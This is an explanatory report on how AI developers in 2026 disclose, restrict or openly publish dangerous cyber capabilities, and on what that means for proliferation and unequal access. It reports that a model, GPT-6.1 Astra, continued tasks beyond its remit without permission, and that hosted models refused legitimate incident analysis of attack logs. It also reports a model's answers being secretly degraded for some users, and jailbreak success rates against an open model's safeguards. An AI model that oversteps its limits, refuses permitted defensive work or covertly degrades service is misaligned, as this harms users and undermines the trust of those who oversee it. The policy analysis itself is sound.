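# Disclosing or concealing a powerful AI capability: inequality, proliferation and outside interference

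## What can a developer disclose or withhold?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes build a model with an ability that could help criminals as well as honest users. The leading example in 2026 is finding flaws in software, which engineers can repair and attackers can use to break in. The company must decide what to tell outsiders about the ability, who can use it, and whether to publish what others would need to run or rebuild the model themselves.

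For several years after the launch of ChatGPT, developers mostly announced a new model, released it in a public chatbot and sold access for other companies' software at the same time. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) reports that this changed in 2026, when developers began giving the strongest models to approved organisations first and to everyone else later or never. It compares this to how companies release medicines in phases or sell weapons only to authorised buyers.

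### Three things that "release" runs together

A capability is something an AI system can do. A developer can disclose or withhold that a capability exists and how strong it is. It can also let others use the capability or refuse to. Developers usually provide access by running the model on their own computers and answering requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Finally, a developer can publish or keep what others would need to reproduce the capability: the training code, the data, a written account of the methods, and most importantly the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking anyone.

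A developer can disclose some of these and withhold others. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a 244-page technical description of a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell access to it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never done this before. Customers of an ordinary hosted service can use the model but never see its weights. A developer can also sell access to a model that has capabilities the developer hasn't mentioned or hasn't noticed.

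A developer can vary permission to use a model by person and by task. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a known flaw in a popular web framework. At the default level, GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. At the second level, it writes the code for security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted, but will not run it against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for a smaller group, writes the code and runs it against a live machine. OpenAI says it trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less and did not intend to make it much more capable, so the three groups of users differ largely in what they are permitted to do.

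The table places five choices on this grid.

| Choice | Who knows the capability exists | Who may use it | Who can copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Sharing with a government only | The developer and some officials | The developer and some officials | The developer, and the government if it receives the weights |
| Announcement with restricted access | Everyone | Approved users, on the developer's systems | The developer |
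| General hosted access | Everyone | Any customer, usually with safeguards | The developer |
| Open weights | Everyone | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who downloads the files |

Every model spends some time in secret internal use while its developer trains and tests it, so the developer only chooses how long that period lasts. Sharing a model with a government alone has also been a stage before wider sharing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that, under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to share their strongest models with the government for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets them.

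A developer can move down the table much more easily than up it. Hosted access lets the provider watch how people use a model, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives this difference a separate cost in its formal model of release. An announcement is just as hard to take back. The paper also distinguishes open weights released with default safeguards from those released without them. A skilled user can remove the safeguards, but they may still deter a casual one.

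### Why the bare news can be hazardous

Publishing a model's weights could help someone cause harm. The reasons for concealing that a capability exists are less obvious, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing them. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

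Bostrom then sorts hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Published model weights fit this category. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous even without such detail. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to replicate it and succeed.

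Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows how this works. Suppose a rival would gain *v* from a capability, must spend *c* to attempt it, and puts the chance of success at *p*. The attempt is worth making only if *pv* is greater than *c*. A credible announcement that someone else has succeeded removes one large reason for doubt and so raises *p*. Some rivals for whom the gamble looked poor the day before will now find it a good one, although they have learned nothing about how to do it. (A rival short of computing power still has its own reasons to expect failure, so *p* need not rise to 1.)

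An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already known. Bostrom points out that an adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and that talk that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. A company that announces how good its model is at finding software flaws may therefore prompt attackers to try the same thing with models they already have.

Secrecy is also hazardous, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues such hazards but expressly declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, so it remains unclear how much they matter for AI. The idea hazard should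 be weaker where the route to a capability is already common knowledge, as it was in the first well-known case of an AI developer holding back a model.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any opening text with paragraphs of plausible prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (in effect, the weights) and more than ten times the data. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it withheld the largest version's weights, the dataset and the training code. It still disclosed that the capability existed, outlined the method in a technical paper and released a much smaller version.

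OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it named the plan "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and pausing to study the effects of each. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the larger sizes. The final version, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement and the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

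By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated it that same month, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. But when OpenAI reviewed the situation in August, nobody had publicly released a full-size model, and several teams that could have done so had chosen not to. During those months, the delay depended on other teams' restraint at least as much as on OpenAI's.

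Researchers did learn some things during the pauses. A Cornell University team found that readers gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI wrote in its closing report that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors can replicate language models without a release. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over nine months is weak support for either side of the argument, since one would expect it if withholding worked and also if the model had never been very dangerous. Within weeks of the announcement, the digital-rights group EFF had objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers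 without providing evidence for them. The danger was more specific with Mythos Preview, seven years later.

### Mythos Preview and the restricted launches of 2026

The public first learned of Mythos through an accidental data leak in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and Anthropic officially announced the model in April. The company gave roughly 50 partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Most of the new organisations provided critical infrastructure such as power, water or healthcare, or maintained code on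 which many others depended.

In the same announcement, Anthropic gave its reasons for haste and for caution. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. When a request touches on high-risk areas of biology or cybersecurity, the system blocks Fable's answer and in most cases passes the request to an older, weaker model. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran on Fable alone. The vetted partners received a version called Mythos 5. The company's head of product management for research told Nolan that the timing reflected greater confidence in the guardrails. Anthropic had also filed confidentially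 for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was due to engineering rather than commercial motives.

With Fable 5, Anthropic gave the public a Mythos-class model but withheld some of its capabilities, which shows why it helps to distinguish a capability from the system that has it. A US export-control order interrupted access to both the public and restricted versions later in June, but the company kept the division. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes November's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the less guarded version.

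Other developers made similar launches in the same months. OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May, about a month after the Mythos announcement. A source familiar with the model called it roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), though Mythos was narrowly ahead on one major test. On 26 June OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the US government had approved them.

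Google followed on 21 July with a model specialised in finding and patching flaws. It limited the model to governments and trusted partners to give frontline defenders a head start, according to Popa and Flynn's *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026). In September it set up a standing scheme for such access, whose terms include background checks on applicants, a ban on sharing or reselling access, and a limit to defensive and research work (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Members of this scheme were the first to get Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, in a version without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Paying customers got a version with guardrails in mid-October, when Google also opened the scheme to hundreds more partners, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini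 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

Not every model held back in 2026 fits this pattern. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference because, according to Xataka, the model had failed alignment tests and continued with tasks beyond its remit without the user's permission. Vetting customers would have done little to help, since the concern was the model's own conduct.

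### The case on each side

The case for withholding is strongest for potential misusers with few other options. A state intelligence service may get a comparable tool anyway, but a petty criminal or a lone extremist probably will not, and so gains almost the full benefit of a public release. Commey grants this point even while questioning the usual arguments for restriction. Defenders also need time to verify each flaw, write a patch and get it installed. A developer that has been too cautious can widen access later, but it cannot take back weights it published too early.

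One objection is that restriction delays only those who have no other route to the capability. A well-funded attacker may steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often can do none of these. If attackers have these alternatives and defenders don't, withholding delays defenders for longer than the attackers they most fear. Anthropic's figures give this objection some support. The company expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June its programme covered about 200 organisations.

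When access is restricted, a company or a government chooses the few who get a valuable tool, using criteria that, as Xataka observes, nobody outside can audit. The restriction also protects the company's lead over its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing of GPT-5.6 but said publicly that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

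Both arguments concern what attackers and defenders would do with a capability once they had it. Other actors may also react to knowing or suspecting that the capability exists. A competitor that reads an announcement may speed up its own work. A government may demand access or forbid others from having it. Bostrom lists a "knowing-too-much hazard", the risk that possessing certain information makes its holder a target. A rival state could come to see a developer with a decisive capability as such a target.

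Silence does not remove the problem, because outsiders who lack facts still form estimates, and evidence of concealment may raise those estimates. A developer also cannot count on choosing when a secret comes out. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster the further ahead their owner is, which would make the most powerful capabilities the hardest to hide. Information about Mythos leaked before it was announced.

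## Does withholding a capability keep it from dangerous users?

The main security argument for restricting a capability concerns proliferation, its spread to more people and organisations. Some people want to do great harm but cannot today. Access to the capability would enable some of them, and in a few fields a single success could be a disaster. Even if this is true, restriction helps only to the extent that these people cannot get something similar elsewhere.

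### Who would gain from access

A large state intelligence service already employs people who can break into well-defended networks, so a model would make their work cheaper but give them few new abilities. A ransomware gang has some skilled members but could use more, and a model would do that extra work. A lone extremist may have neither skill nor colleagues, and would get help that human experts would have refused to give. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability: publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight is most useful to near-experts, whereas trained weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

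A capability can be too dangerous to publish even if almost everyone would use it harmlessly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people can use a model, one in ten million of them would use it to try to kill many people, and one attempt in ten would succeed. That makes ten attempts and one success. The harm from one success depends on the field. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker, and a flaw in a popular program exposes every machine that runs it. Most crimes do not grow in this way, so the argument focuses on biology and cyberattacks.

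### The evidence on uplift and misuse

Researchers call the difference between what people can do with a model and without it uplift. Much of the evidence is indirect, because it is easier to test a model alone than people with and without one. In cybersecurity, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. With five times the computing budget, one of them did as well on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

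Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come closer to measuring uplift because some of them involved people. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad) released in August 2026. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that a smaller version of the model combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 in fees. But the humans were Anthropic's researchers, and an expert may accomplish far more in 20 minutes than a novice would.

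The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperform PhD-level experts in biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. This is weaker evidence of danger than it may sound, because someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. To find out how far good advice makes up for inexperience, researchers would need to give novices real laboratory work, some with a model and some without.

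The best-known reports of actual misuse involve cyberattacks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, describes two. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. In mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country. Both look like capable organisations saving labour, which is a real gain for them, but they are weak evidence about what AI would do for novices. The 2025 campaign used Claude, which Anthropic hosts itself, and hosting allowed Anthropic to notice the spies but did not keep them out.

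A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, involved no malicious user. Commey recounts that OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model the company was testing with reduced safeguards. Restrictions on users could not have prevented the break-in, and safeguards on commercial models then hindered the clean-up. Commercial hosted models refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3.

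In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But disclosing a flaw does not mean that anyone has exploited it. Lambert reads the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working, and warns against concluding much from cryptocurrency thefts, since that industry has a long history of them. So far there is good evidence that models save skilled attackers time, but much less evidence that they make unskilled people dangerous.

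### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing dangerous knowledge can help attackers, but it can also help people defend themselves. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, which effect is larger depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it, learning it from each other or reading someone else's work. It also depends on whether attackers and defenders can understand and use the knowledge, whether a fix exists, and whether defenders can get that fix to everyone who needs it.

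An attacker may well find a software flaw unaided, because there is a constant supply of such flaws and they are easier to find than scientific discoveries. If someone reports the flaw to the vendor, its engineers know what to do. They can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare.

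Publishing a method for making a dangerous virus may help attackers more than defenders. Few would-be attackers could work out the method themselves, though they would still need the skill to use it. Defenders may understand the method but have no use for it, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (the paper's example is HIV). Even where a vaccine is possible, somebody must test it, manufacture it and give it to people one by one, whereas a company can update millions of copies of a program overnight. The case for publication would be stronger if doctors could develop an effective treatment quickly.

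Even for software, a good defence depends on how quickly the fix reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and with a capable model can now exploit it cheaply before the update arrives.

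Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI would usually resemble software less than AI researchers assumed. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to patch than code. In one early case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by voice is useful, so the habit is hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not count the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

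*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) expected the balance between attackers and defenders to shift further towards attackers as models improved. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards, train in new dangerous abilities and learn about exploits they would not easily have discovered otherwise. Defenders need time to study a model's faults, which are hard to fix. Even when a developer releases a corrected version, nobody can make users adopt it, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

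The same paper acknowledges that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI development, by inviting outside scrutiny, speeding up progress and spreading control more widely. It argues that developers could get some of these benefits at less risk by releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. It adds that developers could still publish a model later, once society has become more resilient.

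Seger and colleagues' claims about safeguards have held up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but others have found much the same in earlier open models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

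### Ways around a restriction

If the developer does not publish a capability, a determined outsider can try other ways to get it, including building it independently. OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, but it restricted its model too, so few more people gained access to the capability. Independent development defeats a restriction when another developer builds the capability and publishes it, or is itself the dangerous user.

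Someone who steals a model gets all of it, and can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see. Commey lists theft among the routes open to state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors, but does not estimate how often it succeeds. Victims and thieves both have reasons to keep quiet about it. A restricted release at least keeps the weights on the developer's systems, so a thief has to defeat the developer's security.

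A competitor can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. In this process, called distillation, the competitor sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that the Chinese company Moonshot had partly distilled its open-weight model Kimi K3 from Claude, probably from Fable. This judgement is an inference from the model's behaviour and timing, not a measurement, and thezvi adds that distillation does not come close to fully explaining the model.

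Restricting access to a model should make distillation harder, since competitors need the model's outputs to train their own. Safeguards such as Fable's may also help, since someone copying the public version would collect few examples of the most dangerous work. How much these measures have slowed copying is unknown.

People without permission can also buy access through an intermediary, such as a customer who resells an account. The provider's safeguards and monitoring still apply to the buyer, who loses access if the provider notices. Google bans resale in its access scheme, but enforcing the ban depends on the company's ability to detect violations.

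Foreign open-weight models are the best-documented route to dangerous users, and no American developer can close it. GLM-5.3 came out four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits for part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within the range of chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks in a harder internal test and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 had solved none of those harder tasks, according to Kumari.

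### How far behind are open models?

Several groups have tried to measure how long it takes open models in general to catch up with closed models, whose weights are private. They usually take an open model's score and find the first closed model that scored about as well. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

The most detailed cyber measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work requiring ten years' experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released just under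 seven months earlier. From these results, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence, because it has few of them and cannot always tell why a model gets stuck. The networks also have no defenders watching for intruders. But AISI did little to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The older range of six to ten months comes from internal tests, and Commey points out that AISI has not published a breakdown by model.

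Others have measured the lag with different tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists the group's findings on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

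| Source | Ability tested | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
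| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The figures differ partly because a model can be strong in general and weak at hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when Moonshot published its weights, yet it scored zero on the harder of Anthropic's exploit tests. A three-month lag in general ability is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous cyber capability will spread within three months.

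The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions that anyone can read. If so, the shorter figures in the table may understate how far behind open models are.

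The measured lag of open models also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because 29 more days had passed. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model and then drops suddenly, so two accurate measurements taken a month apart can differ. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing everywhere. It narrowed in AISI's cyber tests, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months to four.

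Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind what developers have could therefore be longer. The hidden part of that lag matters most to a developer deciding whether to withhold a model.

### Why a lag is not an attacker's waiting time

An attacker may need longer than the lag suggests, because the strongest open models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and the software company Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, a much bigger gap than the headline figure of about four months implies. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small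 enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year. In the meantime, an attacker can rent machines or pay a company that hosts the open model.

Running the model is only part of an attack. The attacker must also choose a target, get into an actively defended network and remain there unnoticed. A benchmark tests a few of these steps under favourable conditions.

Other attackers will not have to wait out the lag between closed and open models. Someone who steals a closed model's weights or buys an account can use the model immediately. A particular crime may also require much less than frontier capability, so the attacker may already have a good enough model. And low prices allow many attempts. AISI estimated that one full attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek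 V4-Pro, which is also open. These estimates use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may vary. DeepSeek's model got less far, but at about one-seventieth of the closed models' price, it may be the better buy for an attacker with thousands of potential victims.

The table's figures are best read as rough estimates of how long a restriction keeps a capability out of open-weight models. How long a given attacker needs to find an adequate substitute is a separate quantity, which Commey lists among those nobody has yet measured.

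### Judging a release by what it adds

Kapoor and colleagues, as summarised by Commey, argue that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of the substitutes already available. If attackers can already download something equally good, another model of the same strength adds little danger, however alarming its abilities. By this standard, the security case for withholding a model is weak if it is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, and much stronger if it is well ahead of anything published.

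People sometimes argue too early that open models have made restriction pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap, but the leading open model at the time, GLM-5.2, could not do the hardest exploit work that Mythos Preview could. Restriction kept that ability out of open models for about four months, until GLM-5.2's successor arrived in August. That is a short time, but long enough for defenders to fix some flaws if they had access to Mythos Preview and used it.

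Whether withholding a model keeps a capability from someone also depends on which substitutes they can use. A foreign intelligence service has many, so withholding the model may barely hinder it. Someone without technical skill, money or contacts has almost none. An open model that needs 64 specialised chips would not help them much, but a cheap hosted copy with its safeguards removed would.

Shevlane and Dafoe add a limit to the marginal-risk argument. They argue that researchers should not justify a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer assumes that a rival will release a dangerous model anyway, that assumption may lead all of them to release one. The rule matters less once a model's weights are public, because other developers cannot undo the release by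 holding back their own models. It matters most for capabilities that several companies have and none has yet published.

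## Does restricted access deepen inequality and conflict?

A developer that withholds a capability from criminals also withholds it from many more people who would have used it for honest work. Critics of the 2026 restrictions argued that companies and countries with access would pull further ahead. They also warned that those without access might resent this or spend heavily to catch up.

### Who got Mythos and who had to wait

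When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it named eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security and networking suppliers CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

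JPMorgan was the only bank publicly listed as having access to Anthropic's Mythos, but Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that Bank of America had also taken part from the start and that other US banks had joined since. European banks were still waiting on 21 April, when Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the Bundesbank's chief supervisor wanted European governments to press Washington for access.

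The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to its Mythos model, for a total of 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Eurozone finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May. Clubic's *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos* attributes much of the European irritation to the US government blocking wider access while its own National Security Agency used the model. But the Swiss financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access could endanger the financial system by overwhelming the teams that respond to attacks.

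Anthropic's June expansion brought in many of the countries that had complained. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 countries, all friendly to the United States, including Germany, France, Switzerland, India and Japan. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

### Keeping the best model in-house

Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to some customers, but a developer could instead keep its best model for itself and sell only products built with it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* explains why this might be profitable. A developer far ahead of its competitors can charge a high price for access, so it doesn't need to withhold the model. If several developers have about equally good models, competition pushes that price down, and most of the profit goes to whoever makes the best products.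 A developer with a narrow lead may therefore do best by withholding its newest model and using it to build products that customers cannot match with the previous one.

The developer could also offer start-ups access to the private model in return for a large share of each company. If the model was much better than anything on sale, founders would find the offer hard to refuse, and the developer could enter many industries at once.

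The plan would cost the developer much of its income from selling access, and it would fail once a competitor sold an equally good model. Altman has disavowed the idea, telling an interviewer that "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." For now, the idea is mainly a prediction about what commercial pressure might lead developers to do.

Anthropic introduced a narrower restriction in June 2026, limiting the use of Fable 5 for building competing AI systems. Ng (2026) says in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the company at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. It began telling users about the restriction after a backlash. Ng, who once led the research team Google Brain, accepts limits on hacking and bioweapons but thinks Anthropic was using safety arguments to hinder competitors. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft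 forbidding customers to use its tools to write competing software.

Anthropic has a security reason to stop people from copying its models, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. That justifies limits on collecting the model's answers in bulk, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to help AI researchers in general. The original secrecy made it harder for outsiders to tell the two motives apart.

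### A head start for approved companies

An approved company can secure its software sooner than a competitor that has to wait. Some partners probably also gained commercially. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and in April their smaller competitors had no comparable tool. There are no good figures on how much business the partners gained or how many break-ins they avoided.

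In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects this kind of selection to become routine. In his forecast, US security agencies get a new model first, then trusted defenders, then companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else uses it through limited products such as chatbots, if at all. A start-up that can afford lawyers and lobbyists might get on the approved list, but one that can't would have to build its business on weaker tools.

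Leicht thinks a shortage of computing power would restrict access even without any security concern. A software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, but an AI developer needs computing power for every answer. If it doesn't have enough, it has to choose among customers. US officials had a similar worry about Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that they believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint.

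Prices have since fallen, although Leicht expected the best models to keep getting more expensive even as older capabilities became cheap. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments developers bill by) and $125 per million output tokens. By November, the newer models cost $8 and $40, about a third as much, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model that uses more tokens can still cost more per task, so the lower prices don't prove Leicht wrong. But they suggest that getting permission was a bigger obstacle than price for many companies that wanted Mythos.

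Anthropic's best reply to the charge of favouritism is that partners' fixes also protect people without access. If a partner fixes a flaw in widely used code, everyone who installs the update benefits. For most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In May, it also began letting partners share their findings with outside security teams, regulators and volunteer maintainers, according to *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* (2026).

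This reply works well for shared software but less well for a bank's in-house payment system, because no outside partner will be looking for its flaws. Patches also do not give an excluded company the model's other uses. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is good at security because it is good at writing and understanding software. Excluded companies lose little from missing these other uses while partners use the model only for defence, but they would lose much more if the same access limits applied to its ordinary commercial uses.

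### Countries that depend on decisions made elsewhere

A company that cannot get a model may ask its government for help, but the government may have no better access. European officials saw this in April and again on 12 June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide.

In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue that Europe has the authority to write rules for AI but lacks the means to build the most advanced systems. The European Commission conceded part of this in an action plan published on 7 July, acknowledging that developers outside the European Union create most frontier capabilities and that access to them often depends on opaque processes.

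The United States could also withhold access for reasons unrelated to security. Leicht points out that the Trump administration has used threats over intelligence-sharing to break deadlocks in trade talks, and he expects some future administration to use AI the same way. A country could then meet every security condition and still lose access over an unrelated dispute.

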